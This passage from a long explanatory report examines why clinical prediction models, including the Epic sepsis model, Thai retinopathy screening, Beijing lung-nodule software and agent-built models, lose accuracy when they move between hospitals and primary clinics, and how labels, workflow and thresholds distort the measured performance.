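| Patients with sepsis | 60 (20%) | 35 (5%) |
| Patients whom doctors treat for sepsis | 54 (18%) | 7 (1%) |

A model trained on the last row learns that fever multiplies the risk by 18, although the true factor is 4. If it flags everyone with a fever, it finds 54 of the 61 labelled cases, a sensitivity of 89% in the hospital's test. But it finds only 60 of the 95 real cases, or 63%. The test cannot reveal the error because its labels come from the same doctors who missed the unlabelled cases.

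The second factor varies with a clinic's habits. A clinic that cannot take cultures would record no sepsis cases under the Sepsis-3 criteria, even if patients were dying of it.

Treatment can also change the outcome. Suppose that 40% of patients with certain inputs would deteriorate without treatment, and that prompt treatment halves the risk. A hospital that treats 90% of them promptly will record deterioration in 22%. A clinic that treats 30% promptly will record it in 34%. A model trained on the hospital's records would predict a 22% risk for these clinic patients, which is too low because most of them will not get prompt treatment.

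Once the model is in use, its alerts also affect the labels. An alert that prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics helps create the label it predicted, which makes the model appear more accurate than it is. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the deterioration, the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. In 2018 it released a sepsis model, a logistic regression that scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

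In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on more than 38,000 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre, which had supplied no training data. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. With alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients, and 12% of those had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the missed patients received timely antibiotics anyway.

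Much of the dispute that followed was about labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that hospitals and departments bill differently, and that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) raises the same objection to discharge codes in general, which misclassify cases and differ between institutions. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently, and did not accuse Epic of a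 miscalculation.

Jercich reports Epic's reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. It said doctors and nurses on a ward would use a higher one, and that each health system has to tune the threshold. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The Michigan researchers had reported the same 183 patients as a weakness, because they were only 7% of those with sepsis. Epic's argument about thresholds is a fair answer to the complaint about false alarms, but it cannot explain the gap in AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

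Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the timing directly. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions:

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
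| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage. It resembles the informative measurement described earlier, but here the inputs include consequences of the diagnosis. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspects that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion," according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

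In the last row, the PPV is no higher than the prevalence, so an alert at that stage carried almost no information. The AUROC of 0.47 may slightly understate the model's performance, because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off and followed patients who had neither sepsis nor treatment until discharge, which gave those patients more time to reach a high score. Records also contain less data early in a stay. But the last row matches the situation of a clinic nurse who sees a patient before any doctor has suspected sepsis, and the first row would be a poor guide to what the model could offer that nurse.

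The model's performance also varied within a single network of nine hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an analysis of more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, so in this case moving it away from a leading hospital would improve its AUROC. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases.

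### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of a logistic regression, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had done so. For each system they found the score at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Hospitals | Sepsis incidence | AUROC | Score for 60% sensitivity | PPV at that score |
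|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | One tertiary centre | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | One tertiary centre | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | Six academic and community hospitals | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | One safety-net hospital, serving many poor patients | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the original, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. It still had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But the same score meant different things at different sites, so Michigan's sensitivity would have been below 60% if it had used Emory's threshold of 37.

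The model also needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria in that hour without a blood count, and the study excluded them. A clinic without a laboratory could not use the model for any patient in the first hour.

Lower-tier hospitals again had higher AUROCs, but the model isn't necessarily more useful there. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the revised model in 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in one New England health system. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and few of those patients had sepsis. A high overall AUROC therefore partly reflects how easy it is to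 distinguish very ill patients from people well enough to go home.

Dutta and colleagues also show how much a model's measured performance depends on the label alone. They compared the same scores for the same patients with three official or widely used definitions of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the definition they had used to train the model, 2.9% of encounters counted as sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. Under the CDC's surveillance definition, 2.0% did and the AUROC was 0.85. Under a definition derived from Medicare's quality measure, 1.2% did and the AUROC was 0.94. This 9-point spread is almost as wide as the spread across Wong and colleagues' four health systems.

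The two studies also differ in whether alerts could have influenced the labels. Dutta and colleagues hid the scores from clinicians, so the scores could not affect which patients were labelled as cases. In Wong and colleagues' study, the alerts were live and may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that define a case. They found no change in the sepsis rate after the new model replaced the old one, which is some reassurance, but the old model had been sending alerts too, so both models may have influenced the labels.

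According to Epic's figures, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Retinopathy screening in Thailand

An eye-screening model doesn't take treatment orders as input, but it still depends on nurses, rooms and internet connections. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes how the company studied these conditions with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed the work at 11 clinics and interviewed the nurses. Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the images to an ophthalmologist, whose answer could take weeks. The system was supposed to give a result while the patient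 waited.

Only two of the 11 clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. In a bright room the pupils stay small, and the photographs come out dark or blurred. Ophthalmologists had accepted such images, but the system had a strict quality threshold to avoid missing disease in poor images. In the first six months it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted. Some of the nurses could read the rejected images and found the rejections frustrating. Nurses could retake the photograph, which lengthened the queue, or refer the patient to a specialist.

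The system ran on a remote server, so staff had to upload every image. On slow connections, some images took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

Patients liked getting an immediate result, but a rejected image could mean a day off work and a trip to a hospital, even if the patient's eyes were healthy. Some nurses feared needless trips and discouraged patients from joining the concurrent accuracy study. Such advice also changes which patients are in the data. If those who live furthest from a hospital decline, the study will cover only patients who live closer.

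The measured accuracy was nevertheless high. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) tested the system prospectively at primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The system's sensitivity for vision-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists reading the same images, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity was nearly the same, at 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists. Of the patients the system flagged, 79% had the condition.

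These results are much better than those of the house-to-house screening in India described earlier, although the software and the severity threshold differed. A model can therefore match specialists' accuracy in primary care while the clinics struggle to use it, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how long patients queued or how many went to the hospital afterwards. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues warn that large screening programmes in poorer countries must take workflow and local conditions into account.

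### Who corrects the software

In most clinics and hospitals, a person decides what to do with the model's output, so patients depend on the combined accuracy of the person and the model. In the earlier example, a model flagged 1,114 of 10,000 clinic patients, and 134 of them were ill. Suppose a specialist dismisses 80% of the 980 false alarms, a less experienced clinician dismisses 20%, and both accept every correct alarm. Of the patients still flagged after review, 41% are ill if the specialist reviewed them and 15% if the less experienced clinician did. A validation in which tertiary specialists use the software would measure 41%, while a clinic might get 15%.

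The best-known Chinese evidence on this question comes from two Beijing hospitals, Anzhen and Tsinghua Changgung. Wu You, one of the researchers, told China Daily that less experienced doctors relied more on the AI's suggestions when reading lung CT scans. Wu said this sometimes led to more false positives and longer reporting times at first, while senior doctors performed more steadily. The published papers support only part of this account.

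Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography*, sampled the reports of 12,889 patients between April 2018 and March 2022. At both hospitals a junior radiologist drafts each report and a senior one corrects it, and the researchers treated the senior's version as the truth. The junior radiologists at Anzhen, which introduced the software in January 2019, had these results:

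| Junior radiologists' drafts at Anzhen | Before AI | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with nodules whom they missed | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| Share of patients without nodules whom they reported as having one | 2.4% | 7.4% | 13.3% | 8.6% |
| Share of drafts that were correct about nodules | 95.3% | 92.8% | 91.6% | 93.9% |

After the software was introduced, the juniors missed fewer nodules but reported many more that their seniors then removed. After three years their overall accuracy had partly recovered but was still lower than before. At Changgung, which introduced its software in June 2021, false positives rose only from 3.0% to 3.7% and missed nodules from 11.0% to 11.3%.

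The study had no comparison group, and Anzhen's patients changed over the period. The share of inpatients, for instance, fell from 34% to 15%. Senior radiologists could also use the software, and the share of patients with a nodule in the final report rose from 39% to 55%. Some of that increase may come from nodules that the seniors would once have overlooked or considered too small to mention. If a junior and a senior both accepted a false mark, it counted as correct. Because the seniors' reports were the standard, the study could not measure whether seniors relied on the software less than juniors did.

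Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design in a companion paper, *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency*, which analysed 185,044 CT reports by 74 radiologists at the same hospitals. They compared the change in drafting time for chest scans, where the software was available, with the change for other scans. At Changgung, drafting time for chest scans rose by 0.9 minutes relative to other scans in the first year, which could be due to chance. At Anzhen, the average for chest scans fell from 9.2 minutes to 8.5 in the first year and 6.6 in the second, while other scans took as long as before.

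The pooled increase of 0.86 minutes across both hospitals is misleading because Anzhen's chest reports were already slower before the software, and its share of the chest reports rose from 21% before the software to 75% after it.

The effect on drafting time did not differ significantly with the radiologists' seniority. The researchers suggest that Anzhen adapted faster because its team was more experienced, but with only two hospitals to compare, this is a guess. The two papers give good evidence that results depend on the hospital and on how long staff have used the software, moderate evidence of an early rise in false positives, and little evidence that junior doctors followed the AI more than senior ones.

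Senior radiologists corrected these errors before the reports reached patients. This may matter more for a primary clinic, because a clinic with one doctor has no second reader. Liu and colleagues also note that junior radiologists at leading Beijing hospitals are highly educated, so the results may not apply to primary care.

### From a correct prediction to a benefit

A correct prediction helps a patient only if it leads to treatment that they would not otherwise have received in time. In sepsis, many correct alerts come after treatment has begun. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic has cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its model with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study that reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues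 point out that staff who are more alert to sepsis may also diagnose milder cases. Those extra diagnoses would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if no more patients survived.

In screening, the obstacle is often the next appointment. The number of patients who benefit is at most

$$\text{diseased patients}\times\text{sensitivity}\times\text{share who reach treatment}$$

In the earlier clinic example, the model found 134 of 200 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 67%. If 30% of those 134 reach a specialist and receive treatment, the programme treats about 40 people. Raising sensitivity to 90% would increase that number to 54. Keeping the same model but getting 60% of the diseased patients it finds to a specialist would increase it to about 80.

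Patients with false alarms and patients with rejected images compete for the same appointments. Thailand has had about 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retina specialists, for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes. If a national programme screened everyone with diabetes once and sent the 10% with unreadable photographs to hospital, it would create 450,000 visits, or 300 per ophthalmologist, in addition to the visits needed to treat patients the model had correctly flagged.

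## How much performance is lost between settings

Differences in patients, equipment, recorded data and workflow can each make a model less accurate. In published tests, some models lost half their score at a new site, while others lost nothing or improved. Most of this evidence concerns moves from one hospital to another. For moves between hospitals and primary clinics, the best evidence covers only screening for diabetic retinopathy.

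### Approved models inside and outside their home region

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of AI models that regulators had approved or that hospitals and clinics were already using. The studies covered 209,772 patients. The review compared the models' accuracy (the share of correct answers) with that of clinicians who assessed the same cases.

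| Cases | AI | Clinicians | P value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 81.7% | 77.8% | below 0.001 |
| Within the region where developers built the model | 82.9% | 77.3% | below 0.001 |
| Outside that region | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | 0.48 |

The AI was 5.6 percentage points more accurate than clinicians in the region where it was developed and 2.2 points less accurate than them elsewhere. Its accuracy was 8.8 points lower outside the region, while the clinicians' accuracy was only 1 point lower.

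Distribution shift could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the studies. The figures for the two regions come from different studies, so the models, diseases and cases may differ. The studies span 2000 to 2024, and the mix of methods may differ between regions. Deep-learning models averaged 83.9%, compared with 78.9% for simpler methods, so this could explain part of the gap. The two regional rows also cannot include every comparison, because the clinicians' overall average is higher than their average in either row.

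"Outside" here means another city or country. A model from a teaching hospital in Shanghai would count as inside its region if tested at a community health centre in the same city, but outside if tested at a tertiary hospital in Germany. Chen and colleagues also note that the patients were selected within hospitals and medical centres. Their result is therefore evidence about geographic distance and has little bearing on the step from a hospital to a village clinic. Their search ended in January 2024, so it misses the newest models.

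Chen and colleagues describe the result outside the region as a "performance parity paradox", in which AI loses its advantage but still performs about as well as clinicians, and so could be useful where specialists are scarce. The data are too imprecise to support parity. A difference of 2.2 points with a P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 8 points worse than clinicians to 3 or 4 points better. In lower-middle-income countries, AI was 5.5 points less accurate, but the difference was still not significant because only about eight studies came from such countries. The margin of error there was at least 15 points in each direction.

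Chen and colleagues caution that even a model that truly matches clinicians in poorer settings could be unsafe, because those clinicians may have less training, heavier workloads and worse equipment. In their data, however, clinicians in lower-middle-income countries had the highest accuracy of any row in the table. That average comes from few studies and may mostly reflect which hospitals publish research.

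### External tests in radiology and intensive care

Reviews of external validation give a cleaner estimate of the loss, because they compare each model's score at a new site with its score on internal data. In radiology, *Radiology artificial intelligence* covers 109 studies that tested a model at an outside institution, and compares internal and external results for the 77 that allowed it. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 algorithms from 83 studies in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, and AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* summarises their results. For intensive care, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) examined models that predict death, sepsis and other deterioration from routine records in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*.

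| Review | Compared | Typical result | Larger losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Radiology artificial intelligence* | 77 studies | Performance 6% lower on average | 22% of studies lost more than 10% |
| Yu and colleagues | 86 algorithms | More than 80% declined | 24% declined substantially |
| Rockenschaub and colleagues | 82 studies | AUROC 0.037 lower on average | 49.5% lost more than 0.05 |

Results varied widely around these averages. In radiology, they ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction in performance. In intensive care, they ranged from a gain of 0.140 in AUROC to a loss of 0.391, and 5.5% of models gained more than 0.05. The average loss of 0.037 is smaller than the loss in a typical study because the calculation allows for chance variation and gives extreme results less weight. The Epic sepsis model's performance fell considerably more than the average in its first Michigan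 test.

A loss of 0.037 sounds small, but its effect on patients can be larger than the number suggests. Suppose the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in patients who deteriorate and patients who don't. Sensitivity then depends on AUROC and specificity as follows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{specificity})\right)$$

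At a specificity of 90%, a model with an AUROC of 0.85 detects 57% of the patients who deteriorate. It detects 49% if its AUROC falls by 0.037, and 37% if its AUROC falls by 0.10. These figures apply only if the new hospital resets the threshold to keep specificity at 90%. If it keeps the old threshold, either sensitivity or specificity may be much lower, as happened when a chest X-ray model moved from the NIH to Stanford.

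Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 sepsis competition that illustrates the limits of AUROC. The competing models' AUROCs fell only mildly at a new hospital. But on a score that rewarded timely alarms and penalised false ones, the models did worse than a system that never raised an alarm.

The reviews may also overstate or understate the typical loss. When a study had tried several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one with the best internal result. This can overstate the loss from changing hospitals, because the best result is usually partly luck and the algorithm would tend to do somewhat worse on any new data, even from the same hospital. Selective testing could have the opposite effect. Researchers had tested only 84 of the 572 intensive care models at another hospital, and developers who expect a poor result may be less inclined to try. The share with an external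 test rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% in 2022. Among 75 newer studies of sepsis in intensive care, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found 27 with an external test and three that had followed new patients prospectively.

These tests cover a narrow range of hospitals. Of the 84 externally tested intensive care models, 70 used one or both of two American datasets, MIMIC and eICU, and 36 used nothing else. MIMIC comes from a single hospital. The average loss of 0.037 therefore largely reflects moves between American intensive care units, which resemble each other far more than they resemble a health centre.

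Smaller reviews of particular diseases report similar results. For models that use scans to predict how oesophageal cancer responds to treatment, *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* gives a pooled sensitivity of 77% in internal tests and 73% in external ones. The external estimate has a confidence interval of 61% to 81%, so the true sensitivities may not differ. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, which covers an eye cancer, found only three external tests, and none showed a meaningful loss. One model's AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.931, possibly because the disease progressed at a different rate in the second group of patients. Another ranked patients as well as before, but its predicted risks were less accurate.

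### Retinopathy screening in primary and tertiary care

Retinopathy screening is unusual because researchers have tested it repeatedly in primary care. Uy, Fielding and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, combined 15 studies from China, India and Australia that had collected new photographs prospectively. For the ten studies that reported results by patient, they also compared levels of care:

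| Setting | Studies | Patients | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 4 | 2,666 | 99.4% (96.9–100) | 93.7% (88.8–98.6) |
| Tertiary | 4 | 2,251 | 94.7% (89.0–100) | 90.9% (83.2–98.5) |

Accuracy was no lower in primary care, and may have been higher. Uy and colleagues suggest that tertiary patients have more advanced disease and more often have other illnesses, which complicate the photographs. They also suggest that primary screening programmes may be better organised because screening normally takes place in primary care.

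The intervals overlap, so neither difference is statistically reliable. If the intervals are treated as symmetric, the data are compatible with sensitivity in primary care being from 2 points lower to 11 points higher than in tertiary care, and specificity from 6 points lower to 12 points higher. This is fairly good evidence against a large loss of sensitivity, at least under the conditions of these studies.

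Those conditions were favourable. Every study used a camera with a 45 to 50 degree field of view, designed for undilated pupils, and most photographed the same part of the retina. The task in every study was to decide whether retinopathy had reached a moderate stage, whereas the skin model described earlier had to choose among 419 conditions.

The two tiers also differed less than their names suggest. Three of the four tertiary studies took place at diabetes centres, endocrinology outpatient clinics or similar specialist clinics, where many patients come for routine monitoring. The fourth took place at hospitals and eye centres. The primary studies took place in a Chinese community hospital, an Australian primary care clinic and municipal dispensaries in India. The largest study in the review covered 40,665 patients at 155 Chinese diabetes centres, but it included both levels of care, so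 Uy and colleagues could not use it in the comparison. Since the studies also tested different software, the table does not show how any one model's performance changed between tiers.

Uy and colleagues excluded ungradable images, and this choice probably matters most to a clinic. Suppose that 65 of 1,000 people with diabetes need a referral and that 20% of all 1,000 have an ungradable photograph, similar to the rejection rate in the Thai clinics. If the software has the accuracy in the table for everyone else, the programme's results depend on how the clinic treats the remaining 200 people:

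| Handling of ungradable photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The study excludes them | 99% | 94% |
| The clinic sends these patients home | 79% | 95% |
| The clinic refers all of them | 99% | 75% |

The clinic can therefore keep the published sensitivity only by sending 187 additional healthy people to the hospital.

The reference standard also favours the software, because in all 15 studies human graders read the same photographs as the AI. If a lesion lies outside the photograph or is hidden by blur, the graders miss it too, and the patient counts as healthy. A full eye examination might have found such lesions, but the studies measured only how well the software reads photographs.

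This helps explain why these results differ from the much lower sensitivity found in the house-to-house screening in India, where the graders had photographs that the system did not. The meta-analysis does not include that study.

The PPV still depends on prevalence. Uy and colleagues' pooled results from all ten studies imply a PPV of 45% where 6.5% of people with diabetes need a referral, but only 20% where 2% do, the estimated share in India.

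### Peking Union patients and Baidu employees

*Validating automated eye disease screening AI algorithm in community and in-hospital scenarios* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested AI-100, a program that looks for referable retinopathy, macular disease and signs of glaucoma, in two settings. The hospital group was 166 people at an educational event held by the eye department of Peking Union Medical College Hospital, including patients, their relatives and people waiting for screening. Their median age was 63. The "community" group was 134 employees of Baidu, the technology company that ran the study with the hospital. Their median age was 27, and none had any of the three diseases.

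Nobody in the second group was ill, so the study could measure only specificity there. Specificity for retinopathy was 98.1% on a Topcon camera and 96.3% on a Syseye camera, compared with 93.0% and 96.7% on the same cameras at the hospital. This is mild evidence that false alarms do not become much more common in a healthy population, though young office workers have few of the other eye problems that cause false alarms in older people. Han and colleagues report that most false alarms came from such problems, including blocked veins and damage from high blood pressure.

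The researchers mixed the two groups until the median age was 40 to estimate sensitivity in a community. All the diseased eyes in the mixture came from the hospital, so the estimate still measures sensitivity in hospital patients. It is also imprecise because each camera had only three to ten images with referable retinopathy. A sensitivity of 90% on ten images has a confidence interval from 56% to nearly 100%.

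Screening for several diseases at once raises the chance of a false alarm. Among the 134 employees, specificity was above 95% for each disease, but about ten people made an unnecessary trip to the hospital. If false alarms for the three diseases are independent, the Topcon specificities of 98.1%, 96.6% and 97.4% combine to 92.3%, so about one healthy eye in 13 would receive at least one false alarm.

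The study also compared AI-100 with an ordinary network trained on the same images. Both cameras photographed each employee's eyes, which gave 267 pairs of images. The correlation between the two retinopathy scores for the same eye was 0.74 for AI-100 and 0.30 for the ordinary network. Among other differences in design, AI-100 uses input images 512 pixels across instead of 224, which preserves more of the small lesions, and it checks image quality and prompts for a new photograph if necessary. The study did not test these features separately, so it is unclear which made the scores more stable.

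### Models built by AI agents

In 2026, developers can leave much of model-building to AI agents, programs that write code, train models and revise them with little human help. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-MD-bench*, tested whether the resulting models transfer. Four agents each had 12 hours per attempt to build models for 15 medical prediction tasks, five of which used test patients from another hospital, group of patients or period. The researchers rescaled each score m so that an uninformative prediction, with score m<sub>0</sub>, gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1:

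$$s=\frac{m-m_0}{1-m_0}$$

For AUROC, m<sub>0</sub> is 0.5, so a rescaled score of 0.75 means an AUROC of 0.875. The table gives results for Codex, one of the two best agents, and for a simple model with fixed settings. Each percentage is the score with the shift divided by the score on a similar task without it.

| Prediction and test patients | Simple model | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, at new hospitals in the eICU data | 0.736 (99%) | 0.751 (100%) |
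| Death from breast cancer, in a later period | 0.724 (99%) | 0.745 (103%) |
| Recurrence of breast cancer or death, in another group of patients | 0.372 (100%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| Sepsis, at a new hospital | 0.199 (52%) | 0.231 (52%) |
| Sepsis, at a new hospital, with 500 local patients added to the training data | 0.248 (65%) | 0.299 (67%) |

Codex scored higher than the simple model on all of these tasks but kept almost the same share of its score in the new setting. The four agents' models kept 41% to 63% of their scores at the new sepsis hospital. More skilful modelling therefore raised scores but did little to reduce the share lost, which suggests that this share depends mainly on the data and the task.

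The agents' predicted risks were less accurate than the simple models'. Averaged over all 15 tasks, the gap between predicted and observed risk was 8.6 percentage points for Codex and 2.7 for the simple models. Some agents had submitted rankings instead of probabilities, which does not affect AUROC. The prevalence correction described earlier needs accurate risks, so a clinic could not rely on it for a model with inaccurate ones. But when Zhou and colleagues told the agents to aim for calibration as well as AUROC on one diabetes task, the average gap fell from 17.2 points to 1.6, and AUROC stayed about the same. Codex's average gap also fell, to 2.9 points, when it ran on a different language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

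### A delirium model at a second hospital

Delirium is a sudden state of confusion that often goes unnoticed in older patients. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a paper in *JAMA Network Open* about a model that predicts delirium from hospital records, including written notes. Researchers developed the model at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then ran it live at Mount Sinai Morningside without retraining it. Its AUROC was 0.94 at the first hospital and 0.91 at the second. The median age of Morningside's patients was about three years higher, and the two groups also differed in ethnicity, reasons for admission and rates of dementia.

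This is a good result for a model that reads notes, since writing habits vary between hospitals. But both hospitals belong to one health system, which may share software, templates and staff training. *Early prediction of incident delirium in traumatic brain injury* reports a harder test of a delirium model for patients with brain injuries. The model's AUROC fell from 0.819 in the MIMIC data to 0.706 in eICU, which covers 208 hospitals. The paper also cites earlier delirium models whose AUROCs fell by 9% to 18% in outside groups of patients, compared with 3% at Morningside.

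The Mount Sinai figures may also overstate the model's performance. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* reports that staff at the first hospital use the predicted risk to prioritize patients for delirium assessment. Delirium in patients with a low predicted risk is then more likely to go unrecorded, so the data can omit cases the model missed. If Morningside's staff work the same way, both AUROCs are too high.

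After Morningside introduced the model, the monthly rate of detected delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6%. The patients were somewhat younger than before, so age does not explain the increase. The study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications. The PPV was 25.9% at Morningside and 19.4% at the original hospital. About three in four flags at Morningside were therefore false alarms, and a ward with a dedicated delirium team can handle these more easily than a small clinic.

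### Which models transfer

Models seem to lose less performance between settings when their input is captured in a standard way. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* compares internal and external results for several types of data. Models that used brain scans or electrical recordings of the brain mostly kept their accuracy. One scan model went from 96.4% internally to 98.2% externally, and one based on electrical recordings went from 92.5% to 90.2%. Voice and handwriting models lost more. One voice model's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and a handwriting model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% in a language it had not been trained on.

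There are exceptions in both directions. The performance of a Parkinson's model based on molecular measurements fell from 0.83 to 0.72, even though laboratories control such measurements closely. Some models based on the recordings reached accuracies above 99%, which is implausibly high for ordinary patients and may mean that the studies compared clear cases with healthy volunteers. A model that used photographs of the cervix lost most of its accuracy when the camera changed.

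Evidence is mixed on whether models also transfer better when they predict a clearly defined outcome. Hospitals agree on who has died but not on who has sepsis, so predictions of death should hold up better. The agents' results fit this explanation, as do those of the health-record model that moved from Boston to Chicago, where predictions of death held up but predictions of intensive care did not. However, a review by Rockenschaub and colleagues found no such difference across intensive care models. The change in AUROC differed by only 0.003 (interval −0.025 to 0.019) between models that predicted death and models that predicted other outcomes. Their review is the broadest test of the idea, so the contrast between death and sepsis may be less general than the individual examples suggest.

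Training on data from many hospitals may also help. The agents' models for predicting death in hospital were trained on a database of 208 hospitals, while their sepsis models were trained on data from one hospital system. But the tasks also differed in the outcome predicted and in how the models were scored. The hospital death models were scored by AUROC, and the sepsis models by a stricter measure that penalised late and false alarms. The benchmark therefore cannot show which of these three differences caused the loss. Pooling data from several hospitals can also teach a model to recognise the hospital, as Zech and colleagues found with pneumonia.

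Retinopathy screening has most of these advantages: a standard photograph, an agreed grading scale and training images from many places. Its good results in primary care are therefore weak evidence that a skin, sepsis or ultrasound model without them would also do well there. To find out which advantage matters most, researchers would have to vary one at a time while testing the same model in both hospitals and clinics.

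## Whether general-purpose language models avoid the problem

Nearly all the models described so far learned from an identifiable group of patients. A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, instead learns by predicting text from a vast collection of documents, and can answer questions on almost any subject. No hospital trained it for one diagnosis, so it has no single source site. Its input is free text, such as a doctor's notes or a patient's own description.

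Reading free text avoids some of the failures of models with a fixed list of inputs. A language model can work from a note that has no lactate result, so nobody has to fill in a normal value. The note can also state the units of a measurement, which are missing when a model receives only the number. A model that receives only text cannot identify a hospital from the marks its scanner leaves on an image.

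A language model can also flag missing information. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. If a note has no vital signs, a red alert appears and the clinician can measure them. But flagging a missing lactate level doesn't help a clinic that cannot measure it, and the missing input limits a language model's accuracy as it would any other model's.

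General-purpose models have no source site, which also makes it harder to predict where they will work. Nobody can describe the patients behind the text that trained GPT-4o, so a clinic cannot compare its own patients with them as it could with those of a hospital in Boston. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues point out in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) that most such text comes from high-income health systems. The models may therefore be less suited to the diseases, records and resources of poorer countries.

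### Benchmark scores and the mix of questions

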